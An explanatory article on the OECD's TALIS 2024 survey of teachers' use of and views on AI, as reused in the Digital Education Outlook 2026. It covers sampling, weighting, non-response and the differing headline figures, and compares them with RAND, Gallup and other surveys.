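# Teachers' use of AI and their concerns about it: the TALIS 2024 survey data in the OECD's Digital Education Outlook 2026

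## The survey and the report that made its figures known

The Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS) is a questionnaire for school teachers and principals. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, has run it in 2008, 2013, 2018 and 2024. In 2024, the OECD asked teachers for the first time whether they used artificial intelligence (AI) in their work, what they used it for and what they thought of it.

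The OECD first published the answers in October 2025 in *Results from TALIS 2024* (OECD, 2025; the TALIS report), a general report on the teaching profession. It used them again in January 2026 in its *Digital Education Outlook 2026* (OECD, 2026; the Outlook), a book about generative AI in schools and universities. The TALIS report presents the figures as results about AI in general, which is what the OECD had asked about, but the Outlook ties them to generative AI, the narrower category behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

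### Who took part and what the OECD asked

About 280,000 teachers and school leaders at 17,000 schools in 55 education systems took part in 2024, according to the OECD's press release. An education system here is a country, or part of one, that joined the survey as a unit. Alberta is the only part of Canada on the list, and Shanghai is the only part of mainland China. Belgium appears three times, as a whole and separately for its Flemish and French Communities, so the number of separate places is 53. The survey has grown with every round, from 24 systems in 2008 to 38 in 2013 and 48 in 2018, according to Alison Burke (2025), who presented the results for the OECD.

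Three large OECD members, Germany, the United Kingdom and Mexico, did not take part in TALIS 2024. The OECD's "OECD average" from TALIS is the unweighted average of the results of 27 OECD education systems with good enough data, so Iceland counts as much as the United States.

The OECD lets each education system choose which levels of schooling to survey. All of them surveyed lower secondary teachers, whose pupils are roughly 11 to 15 years old; fifteen also surveyed primary teachers, and eight surveyed upper secondary teachers. In the TALIS report, "teachers" on its own always means lower secondary teachers. Applying a figure for them to teachers in general overgeneralizes slightly, since in some systems primary teachers used AI much less.

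A governing board, with one representative from each participating country or territory, directs the survey. OECD staff, working under the board, manage an international consortium led by the International Association for the Evaluation of Educational Achievement. Education experts draft the questions, translators translate them into each national language, and the organisers test them twice before the survey begins. OpenAI released ChatGPT only in late 2022, so any question written with chatbots in mind had to go through these steps in about a year. That may be one reason the experts chose a broad definition of AI and did not ask about particular products.

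The OECD first asked all teachers whether they had used AI in their teaching, or to help students learn, in the 12 months before the survey. Those who said yes (the AI users) then marked the uses that applied to them on a list, while those who said no (the non-users) got a list of possible reasons for not using it. The OECD also asked teachers whether they agreed or disagreed with statements about the benefits and dangers of AI. The percentages from these questions therefore refer to different groups, and people who see one in a headline can mistake a percentage of AI users for a percentage of all teachers.

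The TALIS questions on AI were new in 2024, so the OECD has no earlier figures to compare with the results, as it does from 2018 for stress, pay and working hours. Any claim that teachers' use of AI is rising therefore has to rely on another survey.

### The TALIS report and the Outlook

AI is a small part of the TALIS report. Gabor Fülöp led the work on the report, and Burke wrote the chapter that contains the AI results. They fill about four pages at the end of the chapter, after the results on teachers' ages, their earlier careers and the make-up of their classes. The other six chapters cover topics such as workload, training, autonomy and why teachers stay or leave. The OECD's press release also covered AI briefly, in one paragraph well down the page, and opened with the finding that nine in ten teachers are satisfied with their jobs.

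The Outlook collects experiments, prototypes and expert opinion on what AI does to learning, and was not written to report a survey. It comes from the OECD's Centre for Educational Research and Innovation, where its editor, Stéphan Vincent-Lancrin, is an education economist. He and his colleague Quentin Vidal wrote the first chapter, an overview of the book. Most of the other twelve chapters are by university researchers. For example, Dragan Gašević and Lixiang Yan write about how generative AI affects the learning and testing of skills, and Mutlu Cukurova writes about how teachers and AI might divide their work. Four chapters are interviews.

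Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal argue that general-purpose chatbots improve the work students hand in without necessarily teaching them anything, because students can use them to skip the effort that learning requires. They conclude that these tools belong in education only where a teacher has given them a clear teaching purpose, and that developers should build others specifically for learning, with teachers involved in the design. The evidence for their argument comes from experiments with students, including a trial in Turkish high schools, and does not depend on the TALIS data on AI.

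In the overview, Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal use the TALIS figures as background. Before discussing how generative AI (GenAI) affects learning, they describe how many people use it, starting with the general public, then students, then teachers. The part on teachers, "How do teachers use GenAI?", consists largely of Burke's results, some in nearly her own words. It also reproduces her chart of teachers' use of AI and opinions about it, with the averages printed as numbers. National surveys from Estonia, the United States and elsewhere follow.

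The Outlook was published in 2026, but its TALIS figures describe teachers in 2024, so they were at least a year old when it appeared. Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal cite an estimate by Liu, Huang and Wang, in a World Bank working paper, that the number of people using ChatGPT grew by 42% between 2024 and 2025.

### Generative AI, general-purpose tools and educational tools

Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal define generative AI as AI that produces new content, such as text, pictures, video, songs, equations or computer programs, typically in response to a question or command (the "prompt"). Most people have met it through chatbots. Other AI systems predict, classify, recommend or rate. For example, they suggest the next film to watch, score a test, or warn a school that a pupil may drop out.

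The definition in the TALIS report covers both generative and non-generative AI. It defines AI as the capacity of computers to do things that people traditionally thought required human intelligence, and gives the examples of making predictions, suggesting decisions and generating text. Of these, only generating text is generative AI. Burke points out that the definition also includes speech recognition, image recognition and learning analytics, which is software that looks for patterns in the records of students' work. A teacher who had only used translation software on a worksheet for a newly arrived pupil could have answered yes to the OECD's question in good faith.

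Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal acknowledge that the OECD did not ask whether teachers had used generative AI or some other kind, and they infer from the tasks teachers reported that most of the use was generative. This seems a fair inference for the most common tasks, since a program that summarises a topic or drafts a lesson plan is producing text. It is weaker for reviewing data on students' performance, which older software does too. In his editorial for the same book, the OECD's Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, writes that 37% of teachers "already use generative AI for work-related tasks", without mentioning that this relies on an inference. On its web page for the book, the OECD (2026) gives the same 37% but says only that these teachers used AI for their job, which is what they had reported.

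The other distinction that runs through the Outlook is between general-purpose and educational tools. A general-purpose tool serves many ends, education among them; an educational tool serves teaching and learning only. This division cuts across the one between generative and other AI, and the authors give examples for each of the four combinations:

| | Not generative | Generative |
|---|---|---|
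| **General-purpose** | Speech-to-text programs, translation software | Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Deepseek; generators of images, video or sound |
| **Educational** | Intelligent tutoring systems such as Assistments, which adjust exercises to the learner; early warning systems for pupils at risk | AI tutors such as Khanmigo and Socratic Playground; teaching assistants such as JeepyTA |

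Educational generative tools often run on the same underlying models as general-purpose ones. Developers can partly retrain a general model on educational material, which they call fine-tuning, or simply configure it by giving it standing instructions on how to answer. A chatbot instructed to ask students a guiding question instead of giving the solution is an educational tool in this sense, even if the same model would give the solution without those instructions. JeepyTA, an assistant for university courses in the United States, is an example of how much developers can do through configuration. It answers students' questions and comments on their essays using criteria the instructor has set, and the instructor can choose to check each reply before the student sees it.

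General-purpose chatbots usually have a free version, and a teacher with a phone can start using one without asking the school. Educational tools more often reach teachers through an institution. Neither publication breaks down the TALIS figures by which kind of tool the AI users had in mind. That breakdown would be useful, especially for an argument that education systems should move from one kind to the other.

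### The headline figures and their bases

A percentage from this survey is hard to interpret without knowing which group it describes. For example, 64% of the teachers who used AI used it to generate lesson plans or activities. Only a little over a third of teachers used AI, so this is less than a quarter of all teachers.

Both publications make it easy to mistake a percentage of one group of teachers for a percentage of all teachers. The Outlook's overview gives the figures for the two most common uses, 68% and 64%, after the words "Teachers primarily use AI for preparation and productivity tasks". The phrase "among AI users" appears only in the next sentence, with two other figures. In the TALIS report, Burke writes that "three in four teachers" lack the knowledge or skills to teach with AI, but only the previous paragraph shows that she means teachers who had not used it. The OECD's country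 note on Chile is clearer, because it identifies the 75% as the average among teachers who had not used AI in the previous 12 months.

A few figures also vary between OECD texts. The OECD gives both 36% and 37% for the share of teachers who used AI. For the two most common uses, its press release gives 73% and 69%, while the TALIS report and the Outlook give 68% and 64%, as does *Using Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the results by Education International, the world federation of teachers' unions. The table uses the figures from the TALIS report and the Outlook. Its figure of 72% for students passing off work as their own is the share of teachers who agreed that AI makes this possible, and does not measure how many had seen it happen.

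**OECD averages for lower secondary teachers, TALIS 2024**

| What teachers reported | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI in their work in the previous 12 months | 36% or 37% | All teachers |
| Used AI to learn about or summarise a topic | 68% | AI users |
| Used AI to generate lesson plans or activities | 64% | AI users |
| Used AI to assess or mark students' work | 26% | AI users |
| Used AI to review data on students' participation or performance | 25% | AI users |
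| Agreed that AI lets students pass off others' work as their own | 72% | All teachers |
| Lacked the knowledge and skills to teach with AI | 75% | Non-users |

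## How the survey turns answers into percentages

Every TALIS percentage is an estimate. In most education systems, the organisers questioned a few thousand teachers and used their answers to work out what all lower secondary teachers there would probably have said.

### Choosing the teachers

TALIS defines a lower secondary teacher as anyone who teaches at that level as part of their regular duties in an ordinary school. The OECD sets no minimum amount of teaching at that level, so someone who mostly teaches older pupils but has one lower secondary class counts the same as someone who teaches only lower secondary classes. The survey excludes substitute teachers, teachers on long-term leave, teachers who also run their school, those who teach only adults, and staff at schools solely for pupils with special educational needs. Classroom aides, nurses and school psychologists do not count as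 teachers.

Participating systems could also leave out some schools for practical reasons, such as remoteness or civil unrest, as long as those schools employed no more than 5% of teachers. Two systems went over the limit. Brazil left out Rio Grande do Sul, a state with 10.5% of its teachers, because of flooding. After the survey, Israel left out ultra-Orthodox schools, which employ 20.4% of its teachers, because so few of those schools had taken part. Israel's participation rate of 80.5% would be lower if they were included.

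The organisers drew the sample in two stages. They first chose schools at random, normally 200, from a list divided into groups (strata), with each school's chance of selection proportional to its number of teachers. They then chose 20 teachers at random within each school, for a nominal sample of 4,000 teachers.

The two stages balance each other. A school with 80 teachers is four times as likely to enter the sample as a school with 20, but each of its teachers then has only a one in four chance of selection, while everyone in the smaller school gets a questionnaire. If a system has $N$ teachers and a school has $n$ of them, the chance for any one teacher is:

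$$200 \times \frac{n}{N} \times \frac{20}{n} = \frac{4000}{N}$$

Under the plan, a teacher's chance of being selected does not depend on the size of the school. The chance is roughly 19% in Finland, which has about 21,000 lower secondary teachers, and 0.3% in the United States, which has 1.2 million. Some actual samples were larger than planned and others were smaller. Spain's had 9,098 teachers from 507 schools, while Iceland's had 1,427 of the 1,982 teachers in the country.

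Teachers answered almost entirely online, and the full questionnaire took 45 to 60 minutes. According to the OECD's *Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS) 2024 User Guide* (2026), systems on the northern timetable collected answers from about March to May 2024 and those on the southern timetable from July to October. This difference of a few months might matter for questions about AI, though it hardly matters for questions about pay or class size. A teacher who answered in March 2024 was looking back to March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, while one who answered in October was looking back only to October 2023. Singapore, Korea and Australia were all on the later timetable.

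### Missing answers and the asterisk

The OECD wanted at least 75% of the sampled schools to take part, and at least 75% of the sampled teachers within them. A school counts as participating if at least half of its sampled teachers returned a questionnaire with at least one answer. If a school declined, the organisers could use a replacement, so the OECD publishes school participation both before and after replacement. It rates each education system's data as good, fair, poor or insufficient. "Insufficient" means that fewer than half of the schools first chosen took part and replacements did not bring the figure up to 75%.

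The four systems that received that rating for their lower secondary teachers were Alberta, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Norway. The table also includes the United States, which came close to receiving it, and Finland for comparison.

**Participation in TALIS 2024, lower secondary teachers (%)**

| System | Schools, before replacement | Schools, after replacement | Teachers within those schools | Teachers overall | Rating |
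|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta* | 46.4 | 56.4 | 82.2 | 46.4 | Insufficient |
| Netherlands* | 37.6 | 56.4 | 73.7 | 41.5 | Insufficient |
| New Zealand* | 28.1 | 43.0 | 73.1 | 31.5 | Insufficient |
| Norway* | 34.1 | 53.9 | 73.1 | 39.4 | Insufficient |
| United States | 49.6 | 60.2 | 82.8 | 49.8 | Poor |
| Finland | 99.6 | 100.0 | 94.8 | 94.8 | Good |

In the charts of *Teaching for today's world*, the chapter of the TALIS report that contains the AI results, the OECD puts an asterisk next to estimates that carry a higher risk of non-response bias. This error arises when the people who do not answer a survey differ from those who do. In the results for primary teachers, the asterisk marks the Netherlands, New Zealand and the Flemish Community of Belgium.

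The size of the error depends on what share of teachers did not answer and how much they differ from those who did. Suppose that 50% of the teachers who answered had used AI, but only 30% of those who did not answer. If 40% of teachers answered, the true share is 38%, and the survey's figure is 12 points too high. If 95% answered, it is only one point too high. For AI use, the error could go in either direction. Teachers who like technology may be more likely to fill in a long online questionnaire, but overworked teachers may both ignore surveys and use chatbots to save time.

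Under the OECD's rules, data rated insufficient should not appear in international tables. According to the OECD's guide, the survey's governing board decided in early 2025 to publish them anyway, with a warning. The four systems with this rating are still excluded from all international averages, so the OECD average leaves out three OECD members that took part in the survey.

School participation in the United States was 49.6% before replacement and 60.2% after, which should have been rated "insufficient". The OECD rates the data "poor" instead, because the country's national organisers analysed the likely bias and found the risk low. It therefore prints the data without an asterisk and includes them in the averages. That may well be reasonable, but the response was only slightly better than Alberta's, and half of the American teachers in the sample are missing.

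The asterisk is also an imprecise warning, because the OECD rates a whole system at once, whereas non-response bias differs from question to question. A figure on AI from a system rated "good" could be badly off, and one from Norway could be accurate.

### Weights, margins of error and a questionnaire in three versions

Each teacher who answered represents a number of teachers, called a weight. The weight averages about 5 in Finland and about 600 in the United States. To find the share of AI users in a system, the OECD adds up the weights of the teachers who answered yes and divides by the total weight of all who answered the question.

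If the design had worked perfectly, all the weights within a system would be nearly equal. They differ partly because the OECD adjusts them for non-response. If only 10 of the 20 sampled teachers in a school reply, each of the 10 represents twice as many teachers. The OECD also adjusts for teachers who work at more than one school, since they had more than one chance of selection. These corrections restore the right number of teachers, but they rest on the assumption that teachers who did not reply are like those who did. Weighting therefore can't remove the bias in the example above unless something the organisers already know about schools and teachers also predicts who uses AI.

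The standard error measures how much a result would vary between samples, since a different sample would have given a slightly different percentage. The OECD calculates it by recomputing each percentage with 100 alternative sets of weights, each giving some schools more influence and others less, and measuring how much the result changes. Statisticians call this balanced repeated replication. The usual 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

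Choosing teachers in groups from the same school makes these intervals wider. With 4,000 teachers chosen independently, an estimate of 36% would have a margin of about 1.5 percentage points either way. But teachers at one school share a principal, a set of rules and often the same software. If their answers are even slightly alike (a correlation of 0.05, say), the margin grows to about 2.1 points. A two-point difference in AI use between two systems may therefore be due to sampling error. In the TALIS report, the OECD comments only on differences that are statistically significant.

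For the first time, the organisers split the teacher questionnaire into three overlapping versions, so not every teacher got every question. A limited set of questions, mostly on background facts such as age and experience, appeared in all three versions. Most others appeared in two, and a few in only one. The OECD tries to base its report on questions that went to at least two-thirds of the sample, so a percentage "of all teachers" in a system with 4,000 respondents may come from about 2,700 of them.

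This has little effect on a single percentage. The version a teacher received was unrelated to their habits or views, so the missing third causes no bias, and in the example above the margin would grow only from 2.1 to 2.3 points. The organisers' simulation of the design also suggested a small loss of precision for questions put to two-thirds of teachers and a larger one for those put to a third. The effect is greater when researchers want to combine questions. If two questions never appeared in the same version, no teacher answered both, so the data cannot directly show how the answers are related.

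The OECD also withholds any estimate based on fewer than 30 teachers or 10 schools. Estimates are most likely to fall below these minimums for questions that only some teachers were asked, which include two of the main questions on AI.

### The questions on AI

The main AI questions are numbers 35 to 38 in the OECD's *Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS) 2024 Teacher Questionnaire*, the international master version that each education system translated.

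| Question | Possible answers | Base |
|---|---|---|
| 35. Ten statements about AI in education | Strongly disagree, disagree, agree, strongly agree, I don't know | All teachers |
| 36. Use of AI in the last 12 months | Yes or no | All teachers |
| 37. Eight ways of using AI, and "other" | Yes or no to each | AI users |
| 38. Five reasons for not using AI, and "other" | Yes or no to each | Non-users |

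The survey asked teachers for their opinions on ten statements about AI before asking whether they used it themselves. Five of the statements describe benefits: AI helps teachers write or improve lesson plans, adapt materials to students' abilities, support students individually, support those with specific needs, and automate administrative tasks. The other five describe dangers: AI lets students misrepresent others' work as their own, makes recommendations that may be wrong or inappropriate, amplifies biases that reinforce students' misconceptions, puts the privacy and security of student data at risk, and suggests unsuitable teaching approaches.

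Some of these statements are much easier to agree with than others. Almost anyone who has used a chatbot would agree that its recommendations "may not be appropriate or correct". The statement about privacy has no "may", so a teacher who agrees with it has to believe that AI does jeopardise students' data. The OECD asked teachers only whether they thought the statements were true, not how worried they were, so a higher percentage for the statement about recommendations would not prove that bad advice worries teachers more than lost privacy.

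Teachers count as AI users if they answered yes to Question 36. A teacher who tried AI once in a year and one who used it daily would both answer yes, and no later question covers frequency. The question's wording, "in your teaching or to facilitate student learning", is also a little narrower than the OECD's usual summary, "in their work". A teacher who had used a chatbot only to tidy up the minutes of a staff meeting could reasonably have answered no.

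Teachers got either the list of uses or the list of reasons, depending on that answer. The OECD marks the list a teacher did not get as "logically not applicable" in the data files and leaves that teacher out of the calculation for that list.

Teachers answered yes or no to every item on these lists of uses and reasons, so the percentages overlap and add up to more than 100. The OECD did not ask for a main use or a main reason. A teacher who had used a chatbot once to plan a lesson and every week to write feedback would have answered yes to both uses.

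The wording of the published results also differs slightly from that of the questionnaire. One use of AI listed in the questionnaire is to "efficiently learn about and summarise a topic". The TALIS report omits "efficiently" and replaces "and" with "or". Some teachers who had used AI to learn about a topic but not to summarise it may have been unsure how to answer the original question.

Two more questions about AI come earlier, in the part on professional learning. In one, the OECD asked whether teachers' training in the last 12 months had covered the use of AI, and only teachers who had done some kind of training had to answer. In the other, it asked how much training in AI skills teachers currently needed, on a scale from no need to a high level of need. The OECD put this second question to all teachers before asking whether they used AI, so the answers include both users and non-users.

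### What happens to "I don't know"

Only the ten statements had an "I don't know" option. The percentage who agree can change a great deal depending on whether the base includes those answers. Suppose 40 of 100 teachers agree with a statement, 30 disagree and 30 do not know. Agreement is 40% if the base is everyone who answered, but 57% (40 out of 70) if it is only the teachers with an opinion.

The choice of base can create or hide a difference between two systems. In a second system where AI is more familiar, 52 of 100 teachers might agree, 39 disagree and 9 not know. Agreement is then 12 points higher than in the first system if the base includes everyone, but 57% in both if it includes only teachers with an opinion.

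Annex B of the TALIS report, which explains the OECD's calculations, gives no rule for whether teachers who answered "I don't know" count in the total used to calculate percentages. The best clue is that the OECD's data files don't code this answer as missing. The codes for missing answers cover questions that a teacher never received, skipped or could not logically answer. "I don't know" is coded as a fifth answer alongside the four degrees of agreement, so anyone who simply calculated the share who agreed would include these teachers in the total.

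A result from France fits this reading too. According to the OECD, fewer than 20% of teachers there agreed that AI helps with lesson plans. If that percentage covered only teachers with an opinion, more than four in five of them would have rejected a fairly mild claim. It seems more likely that many did not know, since fewer than 20% had used AI at all. The published percentages are therefore most probably shares of all teachers who answered, including those who did not know, but this is an inference, as the OECD has not spelled out the rule.

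Teachers who are not counted as agreeing with a statement may have had no view rather than disagreed. For example, 72% agreed that AI lets students pass off others' work as their own, but it is unknown how many of the other 28% disagreed. In education systems where few teachers use AI, low agreement may reflect unfamiliarity more than scepticism.

Unlike the OECD, *Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2026) treats "I don't know" as a missing answer and averages the remaining answers into one score for benefits and one for risks. The scores therefore describe only teachers who gave an opinion, and in some systems they also include primary and upper secondary teachers. This is a legitimate way to compare opinions, but the scores are not directly comparable with the OECD's percentages because they describe different groups of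 teachers.

### The OECD average

The last step is to average the percentages from the 27 education systems. The OECD average gives each system equal weight, so it can differ widely from the percentage of all their teachers who gave a particular answer. Suppose a large country has 900,000 teachers, 20% of whom use AI, and a small one has 100,000, 60% of whom do. The equal-weight average is 40%. But 180,000 teachers in the large country and 60,000 in the small one use AI, for a total of 240,000 out of a million, or 24%.

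The real differences in size are bigger than this. The United States has about 37% of all lower secondary teachers in the 27 systems, by the OECD's estimates of teacher numbers, yet its weight in the average is less than 4%. The average describes a typical education system well, and is a sensible benchmark for other systems. It is not the share of teachers in the OECD who use AI, although the phrase "36% of teachers across the OECD" suggests that it is.

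The OECD publishes two other averages that are easy to confuse with this one. The "TALIS average" is an equal-weight mean of 49 systems, including both OECD members and non-members. The "EU total" weights each of the 22 European Union countries with good enough data by its number of teachers, so it is a share of all teachers in those countries combined.

Averaging also makes it harder to convert a share of AI users into a share of all teachers. Within one system, the two percentages can be multiplied: if 50% of teachers use AI and 60% of those use it for lesson plans, then 30% of all teachers use AI for lesson plans. Multiplying averages across systems gives only an approximate answer. For example, if 20% of teachers in one system use AI and half of them plan lessons with it, while 60% in another use AI and 70% of them plan lessons with it, the shares of all teachers are 10% and 42%, with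 a mean of 26%. Multiplying the two averages, 40% and 60%, gives 24%. A calculation such as 64% of 36% therefore roughly estimates the OECD average, but the OECD didn't measure that figure.

### What teachers' own accounts can show

All of these figures rest on teachers' own reports, not on lesson observations or chatbot companies' records. Teachers may forget something they tried 11 months earlier, or not notice that a program they use every day contains AI. They may also shade their answers towards what they think looks good. It is hard to guess which answer that is, because using AI can seem up to date in one school and like cutting corners in another. The OECD adds that people from different cultures tend to use answer scales differently.

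Teachers' own reports are the best source on what they think of AI and a decent source on whether they have knowingly used it. They are a weaker source on whether AI supports pupils with specific needs, because agreement shows what teachers believe, not what AI does for those pupils.

A single round of answers cannot show causes. If AI users are more positive about its benefits than non-users, good experiences may have persuaded them, or they may have tried AI because they were already positive. The OECD therefore warns users of the data against causal language. A single round also cannot show a trend, and the next data to appear will not show one either, because they will come from five more countries and territories. These are taking part in a delayed round called TALIS+, which uses the same questionnaire and is scheduled to collect data in 2026. Their teachers will be describing AI use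 two years later than everyone else, so if they report more of it, much of the difference may be due to the date.

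## How many teachers used AI, by TALIS and by other surveys

On average across the OECD, 36% of lower secondary teachers had used AI in their work in the 12 months before they answered TALIS in 2024. Two other figures, 37% and 41%, are also cited as the OECD's result, and later surveys of single countries have found between 53% and 85%. Teachers' use of AI has grown a lot since 2024, at least in the United States and probably in the United Kingdom. But growth can't explain the whole range, because surveys of the same country in the same year also differ, sometimes by 25 percentage points or more.

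### Where 36%, 37% and 41% come from

In the text of the TALIS report, the OECD says only that "around one in three" teachers had used AI. Its chart of AI use shows a more exact average of 36%, which is printed as a number in the Outlook's copy of the chart. Journalists used the 36% figure from the start. Chan's *Three-quarters of Singapore teachers use AI, more than double overseas peers* compared it with 75% in Singapore, and School News' *New Zealand teachers use AI more than most OECD countries* compared it with 69% in New Zealand.

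The 37% comes from Mathias Cormann's editorial in the Outlook and from the OECD's web page for the book. Neither explains why it differs from the 36%, and nor does the TALIS report's annex on averages. Sampling error can't explain it, because both numbers come from the same teachers. The simplest guess is rounding, since an average close to 36.5% could be reported as either. The 37% might also include the four systems that the OECD leaves out of its averages because too few schools took part. All four (New Zealand, at 69%, and Alberta, Norway and the Netherlands) were above the average, so adding them would raise 36% to 37% or 38%. That would break the OECD's own rules, so rounding or a small revision of the data is more likely. The difference doesn't matter for most purposes, but 36% is the better figure to quote because it matches the published chart.

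The 41% is a bigger problem, since five points is more than rounding can explain. It appears in the article on the website of Education International, which describes it as the share of teachers "across the OECD" and cites no table. The article is about lower secondary teachers, and the annex to the TALIS report defines four averages for them. Three can be ruled out, or nearly so:

- The OECD average of 27 systems is 36%.
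- A variant for comparisons with 2018 drops Costa Rica and Poland. Both were above the average, so dropping them can only lower it.
- About 70% of the teachers behind the European Union total work in countries below the OECD average, including France, where only 14% had used AI. A total of 41% is close to impossible.

That leaves the TALIS average of 49 systems, which consists of the same 27 OECD systems and 22 others. For it to be 41%, the others would need an average of about 47%:

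$$\frac{49 \times 41 - 27 \times 36}{22} \approx 47$$

This is quite plausible. The OECD's chart shows 21 of the 22, and 16 of them are above the OECD average, with Singapore and the United Arab Emirates at about 75%. The article's range also runs from those two systems, neither of which belongs to the OECD, down to France, so it evidently covers all the TALIS systems. But the article's figures for what teachers used AI for are OECD averages, and it would be odd to switch averages without saying so. The 41% is probably the TALIS average under the wrong label, but no OECD document confirms this, and it isn't a reliable figure for the OECD average.

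### How much of the 36% was generative AI, and how much was regular use

Cormann's editorial applies the 37% to generative AI, a reading that relies on Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal's inference from the tasks teachers reported. Another reason to think that most of the use was generative is that ChatGPT had been in the news for more than a year by the spring of 2024, so many teachers who saw "AI" in a questionnaire must have thought of chatbots first, whatever the official definition.

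The list of tasks also gives a rough lower limit for the share of teachers who used generative AI. Among AI users, 68% had used AI to learn about or summarise a topic, which in 2024 would nearly always have meant using a chatbot or something like it. That is about 24% of all teachers. Some of the remaining AI users will have used a chatbot to draft lesson plans or write feedback, so the share is between 24% and 36%, and probably nearer the top. The editorial's claim is therefore at worst an exaggeration, and it is right about the kind of technology teachers had taken up.

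The rest could include fairly ordinary software. Singapore's national learning platform, which the OECD describes in the TALIS report, has a feature that uses machine learning to analyse students' answers and recommend what each of them should study next. A teacher whose class used it could truthfully have answered yes without ever opening a chatbot. Other features of the platform use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and a teacher may not know or care which features do.

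A more serious limit of the 36% is that it includes teachers who used AI only once in the year, and only other surveys can indicate how much difference this makes. *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), a Gallup survey for the Walton Family Foundation, a philanthropic funder of education, asked American public school teachers about the 2024–25 school year. It found that 60% had used an AI tool for their work during the year, but only 32% did so at least once a week. If teachers in the average OECD system had split in the same way in 2024, fewer than one in five would have been weekly users. That is only a guess, and it may be too high, since the tools were newer in 2024 and more people may have been just trying them out. Still, it is almost certainly wrong to read the 36% as the share of teachers who rely on AI.

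### Primary and upper secondary teachers

In the education systems that surveyed both groups, a smaller share of primary teachers than lower secondary teachers used AI. The gap was widest in Australia, at 19 percentage points, followed by the Flemish Community of Belgium, at 14 points, a figure the OECD marks with an asterisk.

Eight systems have data on upper secondary teachers, whose pupils are roughly 15 to 18. In four of them, upper secondary teachers were more likely to use AI than lower secondary teachers. The gap was 13 percentage points in Slovenia and 10 in the Flemish Community. The OECD found no difference in the other four systems. In the Flemish Community, use was therefore about 24 points higher among teachers of the oldest pupils than among teachers of the youngest.

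The OECD doesn't explain the pattern. One reason may be that older students write longer work and study more specialised topics, which gives their teachers more uses for a tool that produces text. Older students are also more likely to use chatbots themselves, which might lead their teachers to try one to see what it can do. In nearly half of the systems with data for both levels, though, primary teachers who used AI were more likely than lower secondary teachers who used it to support pupils with special educational needs and to adjust the difficulty of materials with it.

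These gaps matter for comparing TALIS with other surveys, because most of the others combine all school levels. Australia shows how large the effect can be. It has about 137,000 primary and 122,000 lower secondary teachers, so primary teachers make up 53% of the two groups together. If their rate of use is 19 points lower, the combined rate is about 10 points below the lower secondary one:

$$0.53 \times 19 \approx 10$$

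A 2024 survey of both groups in Australia would therefore have given a figure about 10 points lower than TALIS, even if it had asked the same question in the same month. Comparing the TALIS figure with a later survey of all teachers would underestimate growth by about 10 points.

### Different surveys, different answers

The table lists TALIS and the main surveys to compare it with. "K-12" is the American term for schooling from kindergarten to the end of secondary school, and "educators" usually includes principals and other staff as well as teachers.

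| Survey | Period | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TALIS, by the OECD | 12 months before the 2024 survey | Lower secondary teachers, average of 27 systems | AI in teaching or to help students learn, at least once | 36% |
| RAND, United States | 2023–24 | K-12 teachers of English, maths and science | AI tools for planning lessons or teaching | 25% |
| RAND, United States | 2025 | K-12 teachers of English, maths and science | AI for school | 53% |
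| Estonian survey in the Outlook | 2025 or earlier | About 4,000 teachers | AI use | 53% |
| Gallup, United States | 2024–25 | Public school teachers | An AI tool for work, at least once | 60% |
| Center for Democracy & Technology, as reported by GovTech | 2024–25 | US teachers | AI use | 85% |
| Gallup, as reported by Brenan | 2025–26 | US K-12 educators | AI tools | 59% |
| Morning Consult, United States | July 2026 | 1,019 K-12 educators | Experience using AI tools | 84% |
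| YouGov, as reported by Illingworth | Published August 2026 | 1,033 UK teachers | Regular use of AI | About 80% |

The American surveys are the most useful for separating growth in AI use from other reasons that results differ, because several of them cover the same school year and growth cannot explain the differences between those.

Both TALIS and RAND, a research institute with a standing national panel of teachers, surveyed American teachers in the spring of 2024. In TALIS, the share of American teachers who used AI was above the OECD average of 36%. RAND's *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals in the 2023–2024 School Year* (Kaufman et al., 2025) found only 25%. School level probably explains much of this gap of at least 11 points. In RAND's data, English and science teachers were nearly twice as likely to use AI as maths teachers and primary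 teachers who taught all subjects, and TALIS did not include primary schools in the United States. The wording may also have contributed, because speech recognition and learning analytics fit the OECD's definition of AI better than the phrase "AI tools". Nonresponse may have affected the TALIS result too, since half of the American teachers in the sample never answered.

The surveys disagreed even more a year later. For 2024–25, Gallup found that 60% of teachers had used AI, and RAND's figure for 2025 was 53%. That is a fairly small difference for surveys with different samples and questions. But the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, found 85% for the same school year, according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026). The 32-point gap between the lowest and highest figures is larger than the growth RAND measured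 in its own panel from 2024 to 2025.

Two surveys published in 2026 also gave different figures. Gallup's *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reported that 59% of K-12 educators had used AI tools "last year", which *Teachers Using AI Got Time Back. Now Protect It* (Utecht, 2026) identifies as the 2025–26 school year. Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), a July 2026 survey for the technology company IBM, found that 84% of educators had experience of using AI tools.

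Differences in who answered cannot explain much of the 25-point gap between Morning Consult's figure and Gallup's. Only 626 of Morning Consult's 1,019 educators were classroom teachers. The others included school and district leaders and curriculum specialists, and school leaders do use AI more. In RAND's 2023–24 data, nearly 60% of principals used it, against 25% of teachers. But even if all 393 people who were not classroom teachers had used AI, about 463 of the 626 teachers, or 74%, must also have used it for the overall figure to reach 84% (ignoring the survey's weights). That is still 15 points above Gallup's figure, and Gallup's sample was also of educators.

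The wording of the questions is a better explanation. "Experience using AI tools" has no time limit and need not involve work, so a teacher who once asked a chatbot for a holiday itinerary could say yes. Gallup's figure covers one school year. Joanna Cannon, a senior fellow at the Walton Family Foundation who works on this kind of research, said on a podcast that adoption figures vary with what people are asked and how AI is defined, according to the summary in *How are teachers using AI?* (Hills and Henkel, 2026).

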